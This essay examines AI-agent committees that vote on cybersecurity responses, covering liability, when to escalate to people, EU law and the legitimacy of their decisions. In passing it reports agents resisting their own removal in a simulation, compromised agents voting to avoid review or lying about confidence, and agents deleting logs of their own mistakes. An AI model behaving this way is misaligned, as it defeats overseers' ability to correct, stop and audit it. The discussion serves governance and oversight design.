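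The framework was designed for single agents and does not cover voting. A company could add the threshold and the list of options to its declared limits, which would make it answerable for both. It would also need to decide who pays when everyone has done their duty and the committee is still wrong. Kang and colleagues include insurers among the parties but do not explain how to share this loss. Their scenarios are invented and the audit results are illustrative, so the framework still needs testing on real incidents.

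### What the records need to show

Dividing responsibility this way requires knowing what each party did. *SecODD* requires a log of the alert and its context, the versions of the models and policies, the agents' confidence scores, the options considered, the commands issued, any overrides and the state of updates. It also calls for an inventory of the AI components, so that an investigator can trace a mistake to a particular model or set of instructions.

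A committee would need to record several more things:

- each agent's vote, the time it was cast, the reason for it and the records the agent had read
- missing and invalid votes
- the threshold in force, who set it and what error rates they expected
- who or what drafted the options
- the target the agents approved and the target of the command

The agents' reasons matter partly because a majority may agree on a response without sharing any reason for it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that agents can automatically record their activities in detail, but their written reasoning may not reflect how they work. Rerunning the decision several times with one record or model version changed, as suggested for appeals, would give better evidence of what influenced a vote.

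Kang and colleagues recommend storing the log where the agents cannot rewrite it. By default, a case passes their evidence check if at least 95% of the required records are available. That may not be enough, because a case that requires 40 records could pass with two missing, and one of those could be the threshold. The company also has a conflict of interest if it alone holds records that could prove it was at fault.

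### Liability in the EU and Canada

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage their defective products cause, even if they were not careless, and it treats software as a product. A company that builds a committee for its own use can count as a manufacturer, as can a supplier whose defective model makes the committee defective.

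If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, without having to work out which vote was decisive. The companies can then argue about their shares. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume its product was defective if it fails to comply. This gives the company a reason to keep good records even when they might count against it.

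A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. One false alarm would not prove a defect, because even a good committee makes mistakes. Evidence that 39% of the committee's responses were false alarms, as in the example with correlated errors, would be stronger.

But the directive covers few of the losses that a wrong response is likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Someone whose family photographs were destroyed could have a claim. A business that lost orders would have to rely on a contract or on national law, such as the law of negligence, and someone locked out of an account for several weeks probably would too.

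In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A company that blamed its committee of AI agents would probably fail too. However, the tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts, and the case involved one chatbot and did not settle how a company and its model suppliers should share the cost.

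Suppliers appear to take that question seriously. Blycha and colleagues quote an investor document in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that it may face claims over its agents' actions even when a customer deployed or supervised the agents.

### Why penalties may not deter agents

Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom. Kolt points out that AI agents do not value these things by default and may not care about their reputation either. Many of their mistakes also come from a lack of competence, and the threat of a fine will not help an agent tell a migration from ransomware.

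Kolt warns that building an agent to care about penalties could backfire. An agent that valued its own money might put its interests before its user's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. In Rehm's simulated fishery, a sentence about self-interest made agents much less willing to accept their own removal, which gives this worry some support.

An operator can still protect people by removing a faulty agent or giving its vote less weight, whether or not this matters to the agent. Penalties are more likely to influence the companies that build and deploy agents, because those companies can respond by testing more carefully or raising a threshold. This requires the law to connect each agent's actions to a company or person.

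Blycha and colleagues propose a system for holding people and organisations responsible for what their AI agents do, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An independent registry would link each agent to a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that can be held liable. Machine-readable contracts and policies would state what the agent may do. Before each significant action, software would check these documents and allow the action, block it or refer it elsewhere, then record the result. If an agent passed part of a task to another agent, the second could have no more authority than the first. The legal person behind the first would remain responsible even after the second no longer existed, so a company could not avoid liability by creating temporary agents.

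For some high-stakes actions, AULA would require approval from several parties. Each party's software would release part of a digital credential only if its own check allowed the action, and the action could go ahead only once enough parts were combined. This resembles a threshold vote, but the software checks whether the action is authorised, not whether the agents have judged the threat correctly.

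AULA would add little for a company that runs its own committee, because it is already clear whom the agents act for. It could be more useful if several companies shared a committee and disagreed about whose agent had approved a response. The registry would identify the company behind each vote, but a court would still have to decide which company was at fault. AULA would also depend on registration, and an intruder is unlikely to register an agent. Blycha and colleagues invite governments and companies to discuss using AULA commercially, so they have an interest in its adoption. They say simulations are under way to measure whether it reduces harm, but report no results yet.

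## When should a person decide instead?

A person should decide when the mistakes they would prevent would do more harm than an attack would do while the committee waited for them. In the server example, the committee should wait for a person when the vote is close and the person can answer within minutes. A brief hold on the server can give the person more time.

### Weighing mistakes against delay

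A committee should escalate a case, which means passing it to a person, when:

S > p × d × t

S is the average saving per case from the person's better judgement, p is the probability that the attack is real, d is the damage a real attack does each minute, and t is the wait in minutes.

Take the committee with correlated errors again, which votes to isolate a server in 85 attacks and 55 harmless cases. The costs and the person's error rates below are invented:

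- Isolating a harmless server costs $20,000 even if someone soon reconnects it, because orders fail and the migration stops halfway.
- Ransomware does $1,000 of damage a minute until someone stops it.
- A person who phones the IT department recognises 50 of the 55 harmless cases, but mistakes one of the 85 attacks for a migration. That mistake costs a further $300,000.

If software isolates every server immediately, the 55 false alarms cost $1.1 million, or about $7,900 per case. If a person decides, five false alarms and one missed attack cost $400,000, or about $2,900 per case. The difference, S, is $5,000. Since p is 0.61, each minute of waiting costs about $607, so waiting is worthwhile only if the person answers within about eight minutes. At night, when the on-call employee might take half an hour, isolating the server immediately is cheaper.

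### Holding the server until a person looks

A third choice is to use the hold on file changes described earlier, but keep it in place until a person looks at the case. Suppose this hold prevents 90% of the damage from ransomware and costs $50 a minute when the server is harmless, because it delays the migration. Each minute of waiting then costs about $80 on average instead of $607. The table shows the average cost per case, including the cost of mistakes.

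| Choice | Person answers in 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | $7,900 | $7,900 | $7,900 |
| Wait without a hold | $5,900 | $21,100 | $57,500 |
| Hold, then let the person decide | $3,300 | $5,300 | $10,100 |

The hold does less harm overall than plain waiting whenever the damage it prevents in real attacks exceeds the disruption it causes in harmless cases. It does less harm than immediate isolation if the person answers within about 62 minutes. If it is already known that nobody can answer for several hours, the software should isolate the server immediately.

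These results depend on choosing the right kind of hold. If the hold prevented only half the damage, the limit would fall from 62 minutes to about 15. If the suspected attack is data theft, the software should block outgoing traffic instead.

### What should trigger escalation?

The rule's result depends on the vote. This table applies the rule to the same committee, without a hold, assuming the person is equally accurate however the agents voted.

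| Votes to isolate, out of seven | Attacks | Harmless cases | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 36 | No limit |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | About 50 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | About 24 minutes |
| 6 | 17 | 10 | About 7 minutes |
| 7 | 50 | 6 | None |

With three votes, the server would stay connected anyway, so asking a person adds no damage. With seven, even a person who answered instantly would increase losses on average, because they would prevent about $109,000 in losses from false alarms but add about $176,000 by occasionally misjudging a real attack.

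A close vote is therefore a sensible trigger for handing the decision to a person, but this would cover only some of the committee's mistakes. The 73 alerts with three or four votes account for 29 of the 70 mistakes. The other 41 come from clearer votes, including six unanimous false alarms.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, found the same weakness in a real panel of three language models. A prediction market lets people bet on events, and its oracle establishes what happened so that the market can pay out. The models read the same search results, answered 1,189 yes-or-no questions already settled on Kalshi, a US exchange, and stated how confident they were. In the table, high confidence means an average stated confidence above 0.91, the median for all the questions.

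| Vote | Confidence | Questions | Majority right | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | High | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| 3–0 | Low | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| 2–1 | High | 46 | 56.5% | 20 |
| 2–1 | Low | 165 | 58.2% | 69 |

Escalating only the split votes would send 211 questions to people and leave 114 of the 203 mistakes in place. Kota proposes automating only the confident, unanimous answers. This would leave 12 mistakes, but people would have to settle 626 questions, or 53% of the total.

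Kota worked out these criteria from the same questions used to measure their accuracy, so it is unclear how well they would work on new questions. No people reviewed the escalated questions, so we don't know how many of the 191 escalated mistakes people would correct. A security committee would also have to allow for agents that lie about their confidence, as the hostile agents did in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

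Letting the models discuss their answers did not remove the need for a person to decide. In a second version of the test, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. When they disagreed at first and then agreed, they were right only 56.9% of the time. Overall accuracy was also lower, at 76.1% compared with 82.9% in the first version, which Kota attributes to models persuading one another of wrong answers. But the models changed 45 right answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to right ones, so persuasion explains very little of the gap, most of which must have existed before the discussion began.

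Some unanimous mistakes came from missing evidence. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in a particular season. The search found ten articles about that season's hosts, none of which mentioned him, and all three models wrongly answered no. Seven agents could similarly conclude that no migration is under way because an incomplete calendar doesn't list one. Software could escalate a case, however confident the agents are, when nobody has completed a required check, such as confirming with the IT department that there is no migration.

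A poor record on a type of case is another useful trigger for escalating to a person. The models' majority answer was wrong on 21 of 50 questions about companies, but the models disagreed on only ten of the 50, so at least 11 of the mistakes were unanimous. A security committee with a similar record on unregistered migrations should escalate all of them.

People affected by a decision can also trigger a review. Kota describes UMA, a service that settles prediction markets, which treats a proposed answer as correct unless someone disputes it within a set period, between two hours and two days. People dispute about 1.5% of answers, and holders of UMA's digital token then vote on the disputed ones, which takes two to four days. The delay does little harm when the event is already over, but an attack on a server needs a faster response. In that case, the committee could apply a hold first and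 let the IT department object to it.

### How good are human reviewers?

The person in the example has so far recognised 50 of 55 false alarms, which may be optimistic. Direct evidence on people who review security agents seems scarce, so the best measurements come from other fields. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

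If security staff deferred to the committee as much as the least experienced radiologists did, they would catch 11 of the 55 false alarms and save $220,000. The one attack they wrongly cleared would cost $300,000, so escalation would not be worthwhile. If they did as well as the most experienced radiologists, they would catch 25 false alarms, but a wait of just over two minutes would cancel the benefit.

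People are more likely to defer to automation when they have a heavy workload. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this affects experts as well as beginners. Shi and DiFranzo warn that people who are constantly asked for approval get tired and start to consent out of habit. They also cite evidence that people accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes too much effort. Time pressure probably has a similar effect, since it leaves less time to check a recommendation by phone.

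A queue also lengthens the wait. Suppose the 1,000 alerts arrive over one day and the committee escalates the 73 closest votes, about three an hour. If each review takes 15 minutes on average, a standard queueing model with random arrivals gives an average of about an hour from escalation to decision, longer than the 50-minute limit for four votes. A second reviewer would cut the average to about 18 minutes. An attacker could lengthen the queue again by triggering many alerts that split the vote.

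A person can therefore approve every response and add almost nothing. OpenAI's on-call staff, for instance, saw no need to stop the scanning that preceded the Hugging Face breach. People can also step in too late, or see only what the agents saw. Only six of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined made clear at what point a person or rule could stop an action.

The argument for having a person decide is that they can look beyond the evidence that misled the whole panel. Someone could have searched for Glen Powell's episode by name, just as someone can phone the IT department. Discord's reviewers caught the software's false matches. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but that the combination helped when people were better than the AI to begin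 with.

As in appeals, reviewers need new evidence and must not see the votes until they have formed a view. An operator can test whether the review works by adding simulated false alarms to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch very few, the operator should change the review or stop counting it as a safeguard.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A platform relying on its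 contract could therefore let an AI committee suspend an account first and provide a human review on request.

The GDPR's introductory text mentions preventing fraud and keeping a service secure as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. But a security reason is not enough unless such a law applies to the company.

The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay loans. The Court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a company whose employee approves nearly every suspension the committee recommends.

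The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that a company could then justify automation as necessary simply because it had designed its service that way. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group that opposes the change. A March draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

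The Council of the EU announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not list Article 22 among the position's GDPR changes. This is consistent with EDRi's account but does not confirm it. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

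Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a fully automated committee with good monitoring and a stop switch might comply.

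The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the EU adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026. The new dates, which Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists from the earlier compromise text, are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery

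Few threat responses clearly fall under both articles. The table gives a plausible reading, which courts have not tested.

| Response | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14, once it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a company's server | Probably not, because the decision is not about a person | Probably not, if the system is used only for cybersecurity |
| End an employee's session | Probably not, if access soon returns | Possibly, if the system monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour |
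| Ban a seller from a platform | Plausibly, if the seller is a person who depends on the account for income | Probably not |
| Close a bank account over suspected fraud | Plausibly, unless an exception applies | Probably not, if the system only detects fraud |
| Stop an AI agent | No, unless this significantly affects a person | Probably not |

Article 14 is more likely to apply to *LiaisonAgent*, which questions employees about suspicious behaviour, than to the committee guarding the server. If *LiaisonAgent*'s findings led to a dismissal, Article 22 could apply too.

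### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

Security agencies have given more specific advice on when to involve a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is non-binding joint guidance from agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well as agreement among the agents when the stakes are high.

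The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agents, to decide which actions need a person's approval. An operator could still set a rule that a split vote triggers escalation, but the committee should not vote on whether to escalate, because compromised agents could vote to avoid review. The agencies suggest requiring human approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. They also recommend quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would stop an agent from erasing the evidence of its own mistake.

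Parts of the guidance are hard to apply to threat response. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out most of the high-stakes decisions they discuss later. They also recommend that agents stop and escalate when uncertain. Stopping is safe if the agent is about to delete records, but if it is deciding whether to contain ransomware, the attack continues while it waits.

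In July, after the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but again called for approval points for higher-risk actions and the ability to reverse what agents do. A hold can satisfy most of this advice without leaving the server exposed. The committee could pause file changes by itself, since that response is moderate and reversible, and a person could then decide whether to isolate the server.

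## What could make such a committee's decisions legitimate?

A committee's decisions can be legitimate when someone who already has the right to make them gives the committee a limited mandate, and when the people affected can learn the rules, challenge a decision and get the mandate changed. Voting can make the decisions more accurate, but it does not create a right to make them. This matters little when a company isolates its own server, but much more when the response affects someone who never agreed to it.

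### The right to decide and belief in that right

Writers often use "legitimacy" both for an authority's right to decide and for people's belief that it has that right, which is called perceived legitimacy. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher treats legitimacy as something public decision-making must have before it can rightfully coerce anyone. In *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (2006), the psychologist Tom Tyler treats it as a psychological property that leads people to think an authority is proper and to follow its rules voluntarily.

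People's acceptance of a committee may not match its right to make decisions. Staff might obey a committee for months because its messages look official, although nobody with authority over the network ever approved it. Users might also reject a committee that is properly authorised and works well. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites a study in China in which legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see even online censorship as more legitimate. Surveys showing that people would accept a committee therefore can't establish that they should.

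### Results, procedure and authorisation

A committee might have the right to decide because its decisions are good, because its procedure is fair, or because the people it binds have authorised it.

Good results may not be enough to make a committee's decisions legitimate, though they are the obvious defense for a security team to offer. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) argues that expertise does not give anyone authority. A doctor may know best, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund asks the expert who claims the right to rule, "what makes you boss?" The same question would apply to a committee that was right 95% of the time. Danaher adds that if only results mattered, cruelty to witnesses would be acceptable whenever it made verdicts more accurate.

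On a stricter view, a decision has authority only if it is correct. In the earlier example with correlated errors, 55 of the committee's 140 responses are false alarms, so nobody would have to comply with those 55. People could then reconnect any server they were sure was harmless, even if they were mistaken.

A fair procedure is not enough either. Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, points out that nothing is fairer than a coin flip, yet the result would give people little moral reason to obey. If a company flipped a coin to decide which servers to isolate, it would treat every server alike, but its staff would rightly ignore the result.

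Estlund's own theory, epistemic proceduralism, combines the two grounds. A democratic decision gets its authority from the procedure that produced it, even when the decision is wrong. But the procedure must be fair and better than chance, and it must be the most accurate of those that people could justify to every reasonable citizen. Estlund's model is the jury trial, where a jailer should not release a prisoner he privately thinks is innocent, because trials have a considerable tendency to reach the right verdict. By the same reasoning, an IT department that disagreed with the committee should leave the server isolated and appeal.

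Estlund wrote about laws, so applying his test to a committee extends it beyond its original subject. The example committee easily beats chance, since it acts on 85% of attacks and 6% of harmless cases. It is less clearly the most accurate acceptable procedure. If a person could check the case within five minutes while a hold protected the files, adding that check would be more accurate and few people would object to it. The unreviewed vote would then fail the test, though it might pass at night when nobody was available to check.

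Estlund dismisses objections that come from a wish to dominate others, and an intruder's wish to stay connected presumably deserves no more weight. But an account holder who doubts that seven language models should be able to close the account is not being unreasonable in this way, so the operator owes them an answer.

### What a vote adds

When people vote, the vote can do more than pool their judgement. It can treat them as equals by giving each the same say, and it can express their consent if they have agreed to accept the result. The argument that a vote among AI agents does neither runs as follows:

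1. A vote treats people as equals only if they cast it or choose who casts it for them.
2. A vote expresses people's consent only on the same condition.
3. The people affected by a committee's response do not vote or choose the agents. The deployer picks the models, the options and the threshold.
4. Pooled judgement is a reason to believe that a response is right, but it does not give anyone the right to impose it.
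5. The vote therefore gives the committee no authority that the deployer did not already have.

An appeal court is consistent with the first two premises, even though its judges bind a defendant who did not choose them. The judges vote to reach a decision, but their authority to make it comes from the law that created the court, and that law could have given the case to a single judge.

A vote to remove one of the committee's own agents is a harder case, because the result also binds the voters. Such a vote might express the agents' consent, if AI agents could consent. But in Rehm's simulated fishery, adding a single sentence could largely decide whether agents accepted their own removal, so such consent mostly reflects the choices of whoever wrote the sentence.

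The third premise is true of a typical committee, but a designer could build one for which it is false. Suppose seven companies share a network, and each appoints one agent, agrees to the threshold and can replace its agent at any time. Equal votes would then reflect the companies' equal standing. A platform could also let its users elect representatives to approve the models and set the threshold. Neither arrangement would give a say to everyone affected. The first, for example, would leave out the companies' customers.

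Danaher considers a related objection, that the people who design an algorithm hold the real power behind it. He finds this plausible at first, but replies that rule by a small group of designers would also lack legitimacy. A committee can hide this kind of rule, because seven votes make one company's policy look like an agreement among seven parties.

The fourth premise needs a qualification, because in Estlund's theory accuracy contributes to authority once people can accept the procedure. Of two committees with the same mandate, the more accurate one has the better claim to obedience, but accuracy cannot replace the mandate.

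### Authority through a mandate

A defender of the committee can accept this argument and reply that the committee does not need authority of its own, because people can delegate authority to it through a mandate that they set and can revoke. Organisations already work this way. Shareholders elect directors, the directors appoint a security manager, and the manager allows software to end suspicious sessions. The fact that the deployer chose the agents does not make their decisions illegitimate, since governments choose judges.

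A mandate from the people who set up the committee can make its decisions legitimate, but only those within the mandate. These people cannot grant powers they lack, and they need to know what they are authorising. For example, they could permit the agents to isolate office computers for up to two hours if six of the seven agents find signs of ransomware. An instruction to "protect the network" is too vague because it leaves the agents to work out their own powers.

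The mandate must be revocable in practice. A company that has dismissed everyone who could respond to attacks may be unable to switch the committee off, even if its policy allows it to. Updating the agents' models can change how they vote, so whoever gave the mandate should reconsider it after a major update.

A single agent with the same mandate would have the same right to act, so the number of votes does not make the response legitimate. A committee may still be better because it is more accurate or harder to compromise, and people could reasonably insist on a committee vote as a condition of agreeing to a mandate.

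### Where consent runs out

The table applies the three grounds to four responses.

| Response | Who can authorise it | What a fair procedure needs | What good results can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the company's own server | The company | Some say for the staff who depend on it | Choosing a committee over another method |
| Suspend a platform user's account | The user, by accepting the platform's terms | Notice, reasons and an outside appeal | Keeping a rule that users can accept |
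| Shut down an outside party's machine | Its owner, or a public body with legal power over it | A request to the owner first | Urging the owner to act |
| Freeze a citizen's benefits | The legislature | Reasons, a hearing and independent review | Asking the legislature for the power |

A company disconnecting its own server is the easiest case. Customers who cannot place orders for an afternoon may have a complaint, but the company does not need their permission. The legitimacy of ending an employee's session is more open to question, because few employees can negotiate the rules they work under.

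Accepting a platform's terms of service is only weak consent to a committee's decisions. Estlund cites the principle that nobody can consent unintentionally, and few people who click "accept" intend to let a panel of agents ban them. Someone who earns a living through the account also cannot easily leave. Abiri argues that large platforms exercise something close to public power without public authorisation. In his view, court-like bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board can justify how a platform enforces its rules, but not why the company should hold that power. Fair treatment and accurate decisions therefore matter more on a platform than on the company's own server, and a committee whose responses were wrong 39% of the time would be hard to defend.

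An outside party has not consented to the committee's decisions. Suppose an intruder has taken over a computer at a small firm abroad and is using it to attack the server. The company can block the computer's traffic because it controls its own network. But it has no right to log in to the computer and shut it down, so it cannot delegate that right to the agents, however they vote. Many countries make it a crime to enter someone else's system without permission.

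Estlund's idea of normative consent could fill only part of this gap. He argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, refusing does not free anyone from it. The small firm may well be wrong to refuse to disconnect a machine that is attacking others. But Estlund finds the idea plausible for authority, not for coercion or other invasive acts, so it could at most oblige the firm to disconnect the machine when asked. It would not allow the committee to disconnect the machine itself.

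The same limit applies to an outside party's AI agent. A committee can end the agent's sessions on the company's systems, but it cannot delete the agent's memory on the owner's systems. During the July intrusion, Hugging Face was entitled to shut OpenAI's agents out of its clusters, but the decision to stop the test runs was OpenAI's.

When a public authority freezes a citizen's benefits, the citizen has not consented either, and cannot switch to another government. Estlund notes that most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so he bases its authority on a democratic procedure instead. A benefits agency would therefore need a law that allowed it to use a committee to freeze benefits. An official who introduced a committee without such a law would be exceeding their mandate, however accurate the committee was.

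### Do people need to understand the committee?

Danaher's main argument concerns public decisions like this one. He calls a system that algorithms organise and constrain an algocracy, and argues in three steps:

1. Legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

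Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. Workers understand that the system is meant to save space and time, but they cannot find anything without the software. He thinks this general understanding is not enough when a government coerces people. People do not need every technical detail, but they must be able to examine the factors that lead to a decision.

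A committee's voting rule is easier to understand than most algorithms, because anyone can follow a rule that requires five votes out of seven and check the count. It is much harder to find out why a model voted as it did, so a published tally can make the decision look more open than it is. Danaher also warns that authorities keep algorithms secret to stop people from gaming them, and this reason is especially strong in security.

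*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a reply to *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the obligations owed to the public. It adds that algorithms do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so standards for human governments apply to algorithms with less force.

The second point does little to excuse a committee, because the organisation that deploys it can have obligations even if the agents cannot. The first point is more useful. A person who receives the reasons, sees the relevant evidence and gets a fair review may lose little by not knowing how the models work internally. A complete technical description would not help them much without those things.

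### The comparison with emergency powers

The argument from speed resembles the case for emergency powers, which let governments act with fewer checks in a crisis. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, lets a state depart from some of its duties during a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must also tell the Council of Europe what measures it has taken, why it took them, and when they end.

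An operator could impose similar limits on a committee by listing in advance the conditions under which the agents may act alone, making each response expire after two hours, and having a person review the case afterwards.

The comparison is weaker on who declares the emergency. In the Roman Republic, a consul appointed a dictator, normally at the Senate's request, for no more than six months, so the dictator did not decide whether one was needed. A committee that votes both on whether there is an attack and on how to respond decides for itself when it may use its powers. An operator can reduce this problem by having a separate program determine when the committee may act, using fixed criteria such as the number of files changed per minute. That program could still be wrong, but the agents could not extend their powers by voting that an emergency existed.

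Emergency powers are also supposed to be exceptional. The example committee could act 140 times a day, and more than a third of those responses would be to false alarms. A power used that often is part of ordinary administration and should meet the same standards. Reviewing all 140 responses at 15 minutes each would take 35 hours a day, which would require more than four full-time reviewers. An operator with fewer reviewers would have to focus on the most disruptive responses and a random sample of the rest.

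Emergency powers normally extend an authority that a government already has. A company has no ordinary authority over an outsider's machine, so it can't claim emergency powers there. The comparison with emergency powers is most useful for a rare and drastic response within the company's own network, such as shutting down a segment when ransomware is spreading and nobody can be reached by phone.

### Separating powers among agents

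Some designs try to limit agents' power by dividing it among them. Ruan's design separates rule-making, execution and adjudication, and places overseers in different institutions from the agents they oversee so that those agents cannot capture them. But he concedes that the design needs more theory before it can count as legitimate, especially to explain why all participants should accept rulings from its blockchain-based bodies.

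Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, divide the work more finely. A "Proposer" suggests an action. A "Safety Oracle" scores how safe the action is and how uncertain that score is, and a separate measure shows how well the system has audited similar cases. An enforcement layer then applies a simple policy:

- If either kind of uncertainty is too high, it halts the action and sends the case for checking.
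- If the action looks unsafe, it blocks the action.
- If the action looks safe, it allows it, though someone may audit it later.

Five further teams of agents, people or both look for failures, monitor the system, verify problems, rank them and prepare corrections. People can set the norms and thresholds, decide when to escalate a case and approve updates. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated the design with a learned map of safe areas and with a simulated medical assistant. The demonstrations show that the software can work, but do not test whether anyone should accept its decisions.

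In the server example, the enforcement layer might halt the server's isolation because nobody had audited similar migrations, so the policy would also need to pause file changes while the case is pending.

In the Alignment Flywheel, the enforcement layer follows written norms from a "governance authority", which is the obvious place for a mandate. The design does not specify who that authority should be. If it is the deployer alone, dividing the remaining work among agents gives the people affected no more say.

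Separate branches that run on similar models may also fail to check one another because they tend to make the same errors, which is also why a second committee is a poor place to appeal. Different models could reduce this problem, but they would not make the branches politically independent. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison argued that each branch of government needs a will of its own, and that its members should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others. One deployer can choose, instruct and replace every agent in every branch, so the branches lack the independence Madison called for even if their errors are unrelated.

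Separation is still useful for security. If the agents that vote cannot change the threshold, and the program that executes the response cannot choose its target, an intruder who takes over one of them gains less power. This works even when all the agents are copies of one model. To be independent in Madison's sense, a branch would have to answer to someone other than the deployer, such as a regulator or an outside appeals body.

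### What people accept

Research on police and courts suggests that people judge an authority by more than its results. For *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), Tyler analysed telephone interviews with 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven things independently affected whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly:

- whether the authorities tried to be fair
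- whether they were honest
- whether they behaved ethically
- whether people could present their side
- the quality of the decisions
- the chance to correct errors
- whether the authorities were biased

A committee could make good decisions and correct its errors well. It would struggle to let people present their side before a response that must happen within seconds. A prompt hearing afterwards is the nearest substitute. People may also look to the operator, more than the agents, for honesty and an effort to be fair. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* reports that belief in courts' legitimacy depends most on whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned about the public, and less on whether they are neutral or let people speak. If the same is true of automated responses, having a named person who takes complaints seriously might increase public acceptance more than adding two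 agents to the committee.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how much people value procedure compared with accuracy. In it, 1,919 American job seekers made eight choices, each between two hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and four other features. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that people chose a system.

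| Change to the system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a person then decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A person reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
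| An independent body audits it for bias | 6.8 |

Involving a person therefore mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that people want an appeal partly for its own sake, not only to correct mistakes. People valued an appeal almost the same whether 10% or 30% of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected, and any difference was within three percentage points. If they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, an appeal that reverses a fixed share of wrongful rejections should have been worth about three times as much to them at the higher rate. But the descriptions did not state how well the appeals worked, so some people may have assumed that a poor system would also have poor appeals.

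Job applicants stating a preference in a survey may differ from people whose accounts a committee has just suspended. The example committee also acts on about 6% of harmless cases, which is lower than any error rate the experiment tested. Even so, the results are a reason not to offer better accuracy in place of an appeal.

People seem similarly wary of automated government decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment in Germany by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich. Participants found decisions more legitimate when AI supported officials than when it replaced them and consistently judged fully autonomous decisions illegitimate. The review also describes a 2024 study in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again.

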